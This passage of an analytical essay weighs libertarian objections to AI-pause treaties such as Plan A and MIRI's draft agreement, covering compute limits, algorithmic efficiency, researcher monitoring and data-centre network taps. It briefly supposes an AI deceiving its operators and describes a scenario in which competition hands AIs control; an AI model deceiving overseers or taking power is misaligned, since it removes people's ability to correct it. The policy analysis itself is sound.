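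The journalist Robert Wright argued the opposite in 2000, asking whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which international inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this "best-case thinking", since a world government might impose large burdens for small gains. Wright's inspectors would need evidence against a freezer's owner, whereas inspectors under Plan A would inspect every large computing site without such evidence.

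Caplan also gave probabilities for a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
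| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two estimates differ by a factor of 250. They also imply roughly how likely he thinks a world government is. If the number of countries either holds steady or falls to one, and x is the chance that it falls to one, then 0.25x + 0.001(1 − x) = 0.05, so x is about 20 per cent. That figure would be lower if a world with a few large states carried some of the risk. Caplan admits that the numbers involve guesswork and says he offers them to clarify the debate.

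On these estimates, the main question about a chip treaty is how far it would merge its signatories. Plan A has no global regulator, so the 25 per cent figure does not apply to it. The plan might still weaken the pressure that, in Caplan's argument, brings tyrannies down. Closed regimes fall behind because their rivals keep advancing. If the leading powers agreed on a ceiling for AI and published the research needed to reach it, a closed regime could keep up without letting its officials travel.

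Caplan answers two objections from Bostrom in a footnote. The first is that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan replies that such a government might itself become totalitarian, leaving no free country outside it. The second is that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest without any treaty. Caplan thinks modern communications would prevent any country from keeping a monopoly on the breakthrough for long enough to do this. Plan A says that a lead of some months could be enough. If that is right, an unmonitored race could also lead to the tyranny that Caplan fears.

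Caplan also argues that totalitarianism is worse than it looks because people in such states are afraid to report bad news, so their rulers overlook disasters. Stalin, for example, ignored the evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An engineer who found that a state's prized AI was deceiving its operators might keep quiet for the same reason. But Caplan adds that these regimes can be very effective once they take a goal seriously, as when Stalin obtained nuclear weapons very quickly.

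He concedes that a slight risk of totalitarianism would be "the lesser evil" if only drastic measures could save humanity, though he wonders whether living under such a regime forever would be worse than extinction. He also doubts most claims of doom. He argues that countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often became rich through gradual growth, while those that waged "total war" on it often starved.

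In a 2008 Econlib post about the book, Caplan wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in it that gave him pause. He was not sure any of the others, including AI, endangered his readers more than air travel, and he had never lost a night's sleep over the thought that a crusade against global warming might end in tyranny. If his 5 per cent is spread evenly, it comes to about 0.4 per cent over an 80-year life, and he expects world government to take centuries. So his chapter is a warning from someone who considered both dangers remote. A reader who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within ten years could accept all of Caplan's history and, by his own concession, still support the treaty.

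### Critics who doubt that AI is so dangerous

Adam Thierer has made a similar argument about AI policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In 2023 he wrote that some officials and commentators seemed ready to replace a hypothetical existential risk from powerful AI with "a very real existential risk", authoritarian control over computation and science. His study *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) instead recommends continuous communication and cooperation among countries, developers and professional bodies. In its summary of the study, the R Street Institute calls a worldwide regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work", arguing that no major power will hold back while its adversaries advance. The institute accepts that treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses, as they have with nuclear and chemical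 weapons.

These two objections are in tension, because a worldwide regulator that the great powers never agree to create could not oppress anyone. They are more consistent as a warning about national governments, which might build domestic controls to prepare for a treaty and keep them if the treaty failed. That warning is a reason to be careful about domestic licensing, but a weaker objection to the parts of Plan A that would begin only once China had signed.

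Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has expressed this fear in religious terms. In a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he suggested that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about existential risk. He said that people usually propose a single world government as the answer to such risks. For AI, that government would control all the computers and log every keystroke, and he wondered whether this would be worse than the risk it was meant to prevent.

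Thiel was an early donor to the organisation that became MIRI, so he has long known the case for AI risk. But he told Douthat that he expected AI to matter about as much as the internet had, and on that view a world government would be an absurdly large sacrifice for safety. His description fits Bostrom's panopticon far better than any of the chip proposals, none of which would log keystrokes. Douthat pointed out that a tyrant would find Palantir's products useful. Governments already buy them for intelligence and police work, which suggests that the means of mass surveillance can spread without help from people worried about AI.

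Another libertarian argument is that governments learn less from their mistakes than companies do. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* (2026) argues that liability, competition and reputation restrain private companies, imperfectly but meaningfully. A government acting to prevent a catastrophe escapes much of this restraint. It can describe its failures as necessities and justify secrecy on grounds of security. It is also hard to prove wrong, because if no catastrophe happens, the policy may have worked or the danger may never have existed. But the restraints on companies also fail when the harm is larger than any company could pay for, which is why Dean Ball makes his exception for catastrophic misuse.

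### Naam and Mowshowitz

Ramez Naam objects that Plan A would violate the spirit of constitutional limits on government. He accepts that its authors are sincere and tried to avoid authoritarianism, but he calls their actual proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and says that the twentieth century was full of such good intentions. In the exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Naam says he wants AI safety work that preserves a private, decentralised society with power spread among companies and governments. He supports third-party audits and more transparency.

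Naam also says that, to change his mind, he would want evidence that AI could improve very quickly, that people could lose control of it, and that it might plausibly act against them. He considers runaway improvement in software improbable because AI research shows steeply diminishing returns. Mowshowitz answers that good models of such improvement already exist, and that Plan A does not depend on it coming from software alone. He suspects that critics would respond to any new evidence by asking for more.

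One of Mowshowitz's two replies to the charge of authoritarianism is that free countries already do worse things to the First and Fourth Amendments, for worse reasons. His examples include the war on drugs, income reporting for tax and the Covid restrictions. He doesn't think these make the United States a dictatorship. A libertarian could answer that existing intrusions don't justify a new one. But the examples do show that a country can adopt a good deal of monitoring and remain far from fascism or communism, the comparisons Naam invites.

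The other reply is that critics have no alternative that would work if superintelligence is near. Mowshowitz writes that he also wants the things on Naam's list, but that "there is no proposal there", only a description of a good outcome. He argues that governments will steer AI development, or private organisations will, or nobody will. If nobody does, he says, competition will push people to hand more and more decisions to AIs until the AIs are in charge, even if no AI deceives or attacks anyone.

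This is a fair complaint about critics who compare Plan A with a future in which companies race ahead and nothing goes badly wrong, but it does not establish that Plan A is better than doing less. A plan can fail to prevent one disaster and cause another, and the lack of a rival plan is little evidence of how likely that is. Mowshowitz himself writes that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050, and that it has real downsides even if superintelligence is coming.

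### Krier's dispute with the AI Futures Project

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, published nine objections to Plan A in July 2026. The AI Futures Project answered them one by one in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier's main political objection is that Plan A treats concentrated power as something AI companies have. Past horrors, he writes, more often came through the state than through commerce. In his view, Plan A would hand the state "the very structures needed for deep repression and control", including taps on data-centre networks and the means to shut down 90 per cent of training compute.

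He also objects that the plan's verification system is "basically designed to detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse". Designs for chip monitoring mostly assume that the cheater will be a company or a foreign government. If an official used the system against a domestic opponent, the equipment would not detect a violation.

The AI Futures Project replies that the US government already has these powers. It can find out what is happening in a data centre. The president could take over a company under the Defense Production Act, or destroy its revenue by using export controls to block its models. The AI Futures Project argues that the taps would spread power by showing the public and foreign governments what the US government can already see. It adds that transparency would make it harder for officials to bully companies, since the executive branch can currently block a model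 without showing anyone that it is more dangerous than its competitors.

One reader of the exchange pointed out that using such powers takes a great deal of political capital and that the government might lose in court. This is a serious weakness in the reply. A president who wants to seize a company today has to do it in public, against lawyers and shareholders, but a later government could quietly misuse monitoring equipment that is already running. Plan A promises that the public in both countries will be able to see what regulators are doing and why. That would protect people only where they can act on what they learn, and Krier asks whether Plan A's authors know how the Chinese state works.

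The two sides also disagree about the several cap-and-trade schemes in Plan A, in which governments would set a total and companies would decide who uses how much of it by buying and selling permits. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, calls this about the most libertarian way to regulate AI. Krier objects that the state would create a scarcity and then profit from it. Larsen concedes that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, which he calls "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects that involvement to go badly.

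Krier's alternative is to continue by trial and error, as societies usually have. He would take precautions against a few specific risks, such as engineered diseases, and he prefers competing institutions to one coordinated regime. He accepts that carefully designed regulation can be effective. He also thinks that people learn to make AI safe by building it, and that a pause at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have left the world far worse off. The authors agree about GPT-2. They would keep scaling until AI was about as capable as people could control, and they say the plan would then allow ten years of trial and error, compared with a few months in a race. Whether Krier's method is reckless therefore depends on how fast AI improves.

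Krier may not belong among the doubters. Larsen thinks Krier does not believe in superintelligence in the plan's sense, and cites Krier's doubt that the economy will grow by 50 per cent in 2032. Krier questions whether a superintelligence has to be a single entity with drives of its own, and says his objection does not concern how capable AI will become. One reader remarked that people who disagree about what superintelligence would do to the world are often accused of not believing in it. Another told Larsen that they very much expected superintelligence, and that this was central to some of their worries about the plan.

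### Critics who take the danger seriously

1a3orn made such a case in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. Answering an argument headed *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State*, he began by quoting someone in AI policy who had written that no plausible future with human-level AI avoided "global surveillance or globally centralized power". He thought a reader could understandably take that to mean a global surveillance state.

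1a3orn's first main argument is that the harm to society will depend on the scheme a government actually builds. Supporters of monitoring had pointed to Yonadav Shavit's design as proof that inspectors could check training runs without violating privacy. 1a3orn replied that Shavit had described a set of unsolved problems, and had warned that the system might have to offer weaker guarantees if they stayed unsolved. Even if engineers solved them, 1a3orn doubted that a government would choose the most private version or install only the hardware it needed. He also expected monitoring to become more invasive if developers learned to train large models over the internet.

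Three years later the private designs are still unfinished. The scheme a government actually built might also be too weak, since an underfunded regulator might miss a dangerous project while still collecting information that somebody could abuse. Without monitoring, however, companies and governments would race to build AI, and in practice that race may also be much less orderly than the free market libertarians have in mind.

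1a3orn's other argument is more about permission than privacy. If AI systems come to do most of the thinking that matters, nobody will be able to run a business or a political campaign well without them. Access to minds above a certain level of intelligence will then be "the most important resource on earth", and a government that allows only some of these minds to exist can prohibit the ones it dislikes. For example, a ministry might refuse to license any model that was good at investigating ministers, and justify the refusal on safety grounds.

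This objection concerns who may change the rules and whether anyone can refuse them, so better cryptography would not meet it. A chip could enforce a government's rule while revealing nothing about its owner, and a perfectly private licensing system would still decide which AI models people could use. Plan A proposes publishing the research so that outsiders can judge whether a banned training method was really dangerous, which would make a false excuse for a ban easier to expose. But the plan would also end the training of new open-weight models, which are the hardest for a government to take away once people have copies.

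Despite these dangers, 1a3orn allowed that the machinery might be necessary to reduce some other existential risk. He asked its supporters to admit that it would increase the risk of a catastrophe caused by a government, and to account for that increase. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, he continued the argument by objecting to Plan A, with more attention to what governments could read.

Maxwell Tabarrok goes further than 1a3orn, though he accepts the danger only for the sake of argument. In the discussion below *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he imagined a pathogen that one malicious person could use to kill billions, and he still rejected mass surveillance. He argued that it would do good only if the government used it to stop the pandemic and then did no greater harm with it, and he thought neither was likely under any familiar form of government. He preferred very good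 vaccines, protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system. These would work even if nobody had identified the attacker, but they would have to be ready before the attack, and he did not show that they would be.

Tabarrok applied a similar test to Plan A in July 2026. In remarks reprinted by Mowshowitz, he said that people should not sacrifice property rights and cede power to new institutions without "an extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions at hand". He asked what researchers could have learned from a pause in 2023 that would have made safe Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model of 2026. Larsen answered that the plan's pause would begin only once AIs matched the best human experts. Tabarrok's test protects people from governments that act without knowing what they are doing, but it would also rule out any delay meant to find the solution, however good the evidence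 of danger.

### Clark's ratchet

Some people inside the leading AI companies have similar doubts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worked on policy at OpenAI when it delayed the full release of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In a 2024 retrospective, which the LessWrong post *GPT2, Five Years On* quotes, he wrote that the more a proposal focuses on risk, the more power it tends to give a regulator. Governments are reluctant to return such power, and he concluded that "policy is a ratchet". He recommended taking a few measures that would be good in any future rather than betting confidently on one model of the risk.

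Clark accepts some monitoring. A reply below *GPT2, Five Years On*, apparently his own, supports better public evidence about AI and more people in and around government who can track its capabilities. Governments could do this by testing models, without any power to halt them. In *Import AI 377*, an issue of his newsletter from the same month, Clark also said he was often confused about policy and called it admirable that MIRI stated its aim of a worldwide shutdown so plainly.

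A year later, in *Import AI 410*, Clark imagined a worried young expert telling a senior official that "something akin to god is coming in two years". The official restricts exports, creates a new institution, negotiates with companies and passes a law, and suffers great political damage as a result. The expert thanks the official, calls these measures the minimum needed to gain time, and says the danger has grown in the meantime.

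Clark wrote this out of sympathy for both people, to show how hard such policy is. It also suggests how his ratchet could turn without anyone wanting power for its own sake. An adviser who believes everyone may die will seldom think a government has done enough. If the catastrophe never comes, the official cannot tell whether the controls prevented it, and so has little evidence that removing them would be safe.

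## How far monitoring would have to spread as AI gets cheaper to train

Cheaper training might also lead to tighter controls on AI. Inspectors can ignore homes only as long as a frontier AI, like a real atomic bomb, takes scarce materials to build. If people could train a dangerous AI on a few gaming computers, AI would be closer to Bostrom's "easy nukes", and the case for monitoring chips would extend to monitoring people.

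Supporters and critics of monitoring both expect training to get cheaper, but they disagree about how quickly and about what governments should do in response.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that takes this problem seriously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The researchers describe their numbers as guesses and accept that governments are not yet willing to sign.

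The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than models near the frontier used in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written permission. Anyone could carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without asking.

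A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the 10^24 FLOP threshold, and nobody can withdraw the ones whose developers have published them.

The draft would also bar anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would be affected. Countries would have 120 days to find larger clusters and bring them into declared sites. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to use them remotely.

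Scher and colleagues expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. To enforce a limit of 16 chips, governments would need compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with technicians who build data centres. Governments could also send the police if they suspected someone was hiding chips.

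Intelligence agencies would search for secret projects abroad, and countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A country could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours of approval. But the United States and China would both have to approve it, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This veto protects the two countries from harassment, but it also makes inspections least dependable against them, even though they are the most able to cheat.

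Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set a lower limit in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page of the book's online supplement, they accept that it would be illegal for an individual to own "more than (say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs from 2024". Gaming computers and AI data centres both use GPUs, or graphics processing units, but the limit applies only to unmonitored chips that cost about $30,000 each. It is sometimes mistaken for a ban on owning nine ordinary graphics cards. The "(say)" shows that eight is an example. MIRI's draft allows officials to lower its own limit from 16 to eight if necessary.

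### What 16 chips could train

An H100 running at about half its peak speed does 5×10^14 useful operations a second, so a permitted cluster of 16 does 8×10^15. The cluster would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which training requires approval, and about four years to reach 10^24, the point at which the treaty bans it. Scher and colleagues halve these times because they assume a less precise number format in which the chip runs twice as fast. At the slower speed, the cluster would reach the limit for modifying an existing model, 10^23 FLOP, in about five months.

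These times hold only if algorithms do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 (3^5) over five years. A model that once took 10^24 FLOP would then take about 4×10^21, and the 16 chips could train it in six days.

The coalition would have to divide the hardware limit by three every year to keep the original protection. The limit would fall below a single H100 in less than three years. After five years it would be a fifteenth of an H100, roughly the raw speed of a gaming graphics card. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that on such trends any "non-draconian verification regime would only be able to survive a few years".

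This does not mean that a gaming computer could train a superintelligence in five years. MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP because it expects models of that size to be safe with 2025 algorithms. If a dangerous model required 10^27 FLOP with those algorithms, annual tripling would take about six more years to close the gap. The calculation shows how quickly a fixed limit would lose its value, but it can't show when the danger would arrive because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need.

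### Newer estimates

Tripling each year may be an underestimate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) used a figure of 3.22, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. It comes from the falling price of running open-weight models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The figure is therefore a better guide to the cost of using a model than of training one.

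Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives the most recent estimate for training as a whole. Its best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent interval from two to 50. This includes the later stages of training that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Replacing the tripling with a tenfold gain shortens the life of MIRI's limits considerably:

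| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the ability that took 10^24 FLOP takes 10^22 | Time 16 H100s would need to train it after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 6.6 | 45 days |
| 3× (used by Scher and colleagues) | 4.2 | 6 days |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2 | 21 minutes |
| 50× (high end of Epoch AI's interval) | 1.2 | less than a second |

At 10^22 FLOP, a developer would no longer need anyone's permission. The lower rows of the last column are hard to believe, which is a good reason not to extend the fastest rates over five years. Epoch AI makes a similar point about past progress. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, and a tenfold annual gain over that period would make it about a million times more efficient, even though the two designs are not very different. The estimates rely on few data points, and most developers keep their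 figures secret.

Members of the MIRI team that wrote the treaty also use high estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers can match an ability that others have already reached. At 60 times a year, the compute needed to match a given ability halves every two months. This kind of progress matters most for monitoring, because a small group that eventually reaches a dangerous level of ability is a threat even if it never overtakes the leading companies.

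### Would small clusters share the gains?

All these rates come from a period when companies spent more on computing every year, and some of the gains may depend on that spending. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

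Epoch AI reports that a modern transformer needed about a sixth of the compute that the older network did in a run of 10^15 FLOP, and a twenty-sixth in a run 30 times larger. If much of the past gain came from scale, a cap on large runs would itself slow progress, and governments might have less reason to monitor researchers. Libertarians who could tolerate rules for data centres but not for scientists would welcome that.

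The experiments do not show this for the clusters that MIRI would leave unmonitored. None of them used more than 10^18 FLOP, and 16 H100s could perform 10,000 times as many operations in two weeks. A cluster of that size is small compared with a frontier data centre but large enough to benefit from many of the same improvements.

Better data may also explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. Developers now filter their training data carefully and train small models on the output of larger ones. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. A small developer could benefit from such methods as long as stronger models remained available, and MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models. Epoch AI also notes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training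 compute. A cap on chips would therefore probably slow progress on small computers without stopping it.

### Monitoring researchers

MIRI would therefore restrict research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about this, but that without it AI would keep improving under any limit on chips. Their draft covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers alternatives to machine learning, better AI chips, and methods for training a model across many small sites. Officials would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as medicine or robotics, would remain unrestricted.

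To verify the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on closely related ones. A researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. The coalition might also track these researchers' locations and employers, and place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from banned research.

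MIRI thinks such monitoring is feasible because few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and several million, perhaps tens of millions, understand the basics.

Monitoring 5,000 people is far more limited than Bostrom's panopticon, but much more personal than a register of chips. A researcher who had left the field years ago and broken no rule might have to tell officials about a new job. The number of people to watch would also grow as the necessary hardware became more common. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Chip monitoring would then no longer help, and interviews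 and whistleblowers would be least reliable.

The draft's precedents will not reassure people in the cypherpunk tradition. They include the American export rules that treated encryption as a munition until 1996 and the law that lets the government order inventors to keep their patent applications secret. The government has used that law hundreds of times against cryptography. These examples show that a democracy can restrict research, but also that such restrictions can work poorly, since strong encryption spread anyway.

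The International Science and Technology Center was founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Governments could likewise pay AI researchers to work on something else. This would require less coercion, but someone would still have to check on the researchers who refused.

Another way to avoid monitoring researchers would be to restrict chips much more severely. Several readers of *AI 2040* suggested cutting the supply of new chips or dismantling the factories, without restricting algorithms. One thought that heavy limits on compute might gain 15 to 30 years. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of running today's AI. Destroying chips would also make any hidden stock more valuable,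 because chips would be scarce. A libertarian would have to choose between destroying an enormous amount of property and accepting a smaller but lasting intrusion into scientists' lives.

### Scattered chips and household computers

Limits on cluster size also assume that a developer needs its chips in one place. Some groups have openly trained models on chips at several sites. Alexander reports in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the largest successful run of this kind reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and that it used dedicated AI chips. Household devices would do worse, because they have less memory and slower connections. For now, this supports the view that governments can concentrate on data centres. But if training efficiency tripled every year, it would close the thousandfold gap in about six years, and if it rose tenfold every year, in three.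 After that, scattered chips could match today's frontier, though not necessarily the frontier at that time.

Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. Alexander argues that even the Chinese government could not recruit that many in secret. At present this is a strong reason not to inspect homes, but it would weaken as training became more efficient. If the world has about 8 billion of these devices, 5 to 10 per cent is 400 to 800 million. After five years, matching today's frontier would take 1.6 to 3.3 million devices if training efficiency tripled each year, or 4,000 to 8,000 if it rose tenfold each year. Plan A aims to avoid such rates by holding back improvements in algorithms.

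The plan has a fallback if the quantity of consumer hardware approaches twice its present level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Governments could cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, have manufacturers redesign chips so that the chips cannot train AI, or do both and exempt the redesigned chips from the cap. Alexander emphasises that nobody would need a licence for a laptop. People might pay a tax for a while, but it would be unnecessary if the redesign worked.

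This fallback would involve hardly any surveillance, but it would limit the freedom to compute. The owner of a redesigned laptop could not use it for one kind of calculation, whatever the purpose. A redesign would also not change the billions of devices people already own. As Alexander describes it, the fallback depends on how much hardware exists. If algorithms became three times as efficient, the same hardware could train three times as many models of a given ability, so governments might need to act well before production doubled.

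Powerful gaming hardware would probably come under control before ordinary laptops. Someone who helped write the book's supplement expects some desktop graphics cards marketed for AI work to count as AI chips. The same person thinks a ban on the best consumer graphics cards would be tolerable, but a ban on laptops would be very costly or impossible. American export policy could move in this direction without a treaty. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the Commerce Department monitor the flow of consumer GPUs to countries of concern and tighten licensing for future consumer GPUs that are well suited to large AI workloads.

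Even a fixed limit would affect more people over time. If the price of computing falls by 30 per cent a year, the rate Alexander gives, the equivalent of 16 H100s will drop from about half a million dollars to about $14,000 in ten years, which a serious hobbyist could afford. MIRI's restrictions on chip research are meant to slow that fall.

### Barnett's argument about an indefinite pause

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that as AI gets cheaper to train, a long pause would eventually have to become tyrannical. He considered restrictions with no fixed end that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, and put the chance of such restrictions at between 10 and 50 per cent.

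Barnett starts from an estimate that the human brain does about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 in 30 years. He infers that developers should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about that much compute, which cost around $1 million when he wrote. This is also the limit above which MIRI would ban training runs, and 16 H100s could reach it in four years. The brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and uses 12 watts, so the finished AI might run on a household device.

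He also argues that a ban could not keep the cost of computing high for long. The price has halved every two or three years since 1945. If a ban made hardware 11 times as expensive, it would take three and a half halvings, or about a decade, to cancel the increase. Algorithms improve even faster, and researchers can improve them with small experiments and share the results online. To stop this, governments would have to suppress what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

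Monitoring would also have to cover every country. Barnett thinks a country that broke the ban might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have not managed to abolish tax havens, even though a country gains much less from being one. He concludes that it would plausibly take "a global police state" to sustain the pause for more than a few decades. He compares this with Bostrom's panopticon, but says he is uncertain.

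Barnett's argument is stronger for software than for hardware. The price of computing fell because large companies invested heavily in better chips, which they made in factories that governments can find. A coalition that controlled those factories could slow the trend. Algorithms don't need factories, which is why MIRI resorts to monitoring researchers, and why Barnett's argument applies especially to MIRI's treaty, which has no end date. MIRI would lift the restrictions only under conditions such as a record of solving AI safety problems over several years.

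One reader replied that states would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarianism. Barnett had allowed for this. If governments will not accept what a lasting pause requires, the pause will fail, and he regards that as another reason not to campaign for one. Still, the danger is less frightening if the reader is right, because demanding too much surveillance would most likely end the agreement rather than lead to totalitarianism.

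### Whether a time limit solves the problem

Barnett says much less against a brief pause and is unsure of its merits. His argument therefore does not rule out Alexander's answer in *Introducing Plan A*, that the deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, before small computers become dangerous.

Whether ten years is short enough depends on how quickly algorithms become more efficient. In a year, 16 H100s can do about 2.5×10^23 operations. If a dangerous AI would take 10^26 FLOP with the algorithms in use when the deal began, governments would have to hold efficiency gains below about 1.8 times a year to keep it out of reach of such a cluster for ten years. If it would take 10^28 FLOP, they could tolerate gains of 2.9 times a year. Both rates are below the historical estimate of three and far below Epoch AI's best guess of ten. So a time limit helps, but Plan A would also have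 to slow algorithmic progress substantially while requiring companies to publish their research.

Barnett also doubts that a temporary pause would stay temporary. In 2011 Germany suspended part of its nuclear power industry for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. He expects something similar for AI, because nobody has a test that could prove a new system safe. Unused computing power would also build up during a long pause, so ending the pause might cause a sudden jump in AI ability that governments would be afraid to allow. But some moratoriums have ended, including the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 one on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Plan A would let AI advance under a rising cap instead of halting it completely, which should reduce the jump.

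MIRI objects that a decade may be too short. Plan A relies on AIs to do much of the safety research, and Scher and colleagues call a similar plan "an irresponsible gamble". The first AIs able to help might not solve the safety problem quickly, and more capable ones might not be trustworthy. If MIRI is right, the decade would end with the problem unsolved and cheap hardware more dangerous than before. Governments would then have to choose between ending the controls and extending them to more people.

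Even if the research succeeds, something would have to stop people from training dangerous AIs on cheap computers. Alexander says that once people are very sure some AIs are safe, Plan A would give those AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while governments, elected or not, continued to make policy. The AIs could then take until 2100 to develop superintelligence if they needed to, because they could prevent anyone from breaking the agreement. After the time limit, the world would therefore no longer rely on human inspectors, but the monitoring might continue.

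## What inspectors could read, and what constitutional law would forbid

Even if dangerous AI stays too expensive to train at home, inspectors might learn what people type in their homes without entering them, because chatbots run in the data centres that inspectors would monitor. How much the inspectors could read depends on what they want to check.

### Hardware, workloads and words

Some checks need only facts about hardware, such as how many chips a building contains. Others need metadata about a workload, such as how long a job ran and how many operations it performed. The most intrusive need content, meaning the prompts people write and the answers they receive.

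| What the inspector wants to know | Information needed | Does it expose prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips here? | Serial numbers and a count | No |
| How large was this training run? | Number of chips, running time, total FLOP | No |
| Are these chips serving users instead of training a model? | The volume of data passing between groups of chips | No, if limits on that volume are enough |
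| Did an approved model write these answers? | The model and a sample of prompts and answers | Yes, for the sample |
| Is anyone using the model for a forbidden purpose? | What the prompts mean | Yes, to a person or to software |

Inspectors could partly separate training from inference without reading anything. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters. If each rack of chips could send only 10 megabytes a second, one set of corrections for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours to send, while users' text would fit easily. But some training methods compress the corrections and send them less often. With these methods, by one rough estimate, the limit would make training only about ten times slower. A government that wanted more certainty would have to examine the traffic itself.

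### How network taps work

A network tap copies the data on a cable. On an optical fibre, a splitter diverts part of the light to another device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every data cable between an AI cluster and the outside world. The taps would compute hashes of the traffic, the kind of fingerprint others have proposed for training snapshots. An auditor could later pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a privacy-preserving facility.

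MIRI has published a similar design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. The operator keeps the readable data, and inspectors open random samples in a secure environment with no network connection. A computer there could run the declared model on a recorded prompt to check whether it produces the recorded answer.

Random sampling would expose few people. If one exchange in 1,000 broke the rules, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one violation about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999^3000). If a service handled a billion exchanges a day and an auditor sampled 3,000 of them, each exchange would have a three-in-a-million chance of being opened. But an auditor who could choose the hashes might ask for one journalist's conversations. To protect privacy, the system would therefore need a random selection process that neither the auditor nor the operator could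 rig.

The computer that repeats the calculation must also have the prompts in readable form. Engineers hope to limit what it could secretly leak to about a kilobit a second. This limit would protect a company's model far better than its customers' conversations, because leaking a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years at that rate, while leaking a 1,000-word conversation would take less than a minute.

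Zero-knowledge proofs could let inspectors confirm that a model produced an answer without seeing the prompt. In one small test, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as running the model. Sampling would reduce the work, since the operator would need proofs for only a tiny fraction of the output, but long conversations might multiply it again.

MIRI's design is meant to serve many purposes, including checking that companies deploy only approved models and that nobody uses them in blacklisted ways. Inspectors can check the model by repeating a calculation, but checking the use requires someone or something to interpret what the user wanted. A government could therefore make the same equipment much more intrusive by adding a rule about how models may be used.

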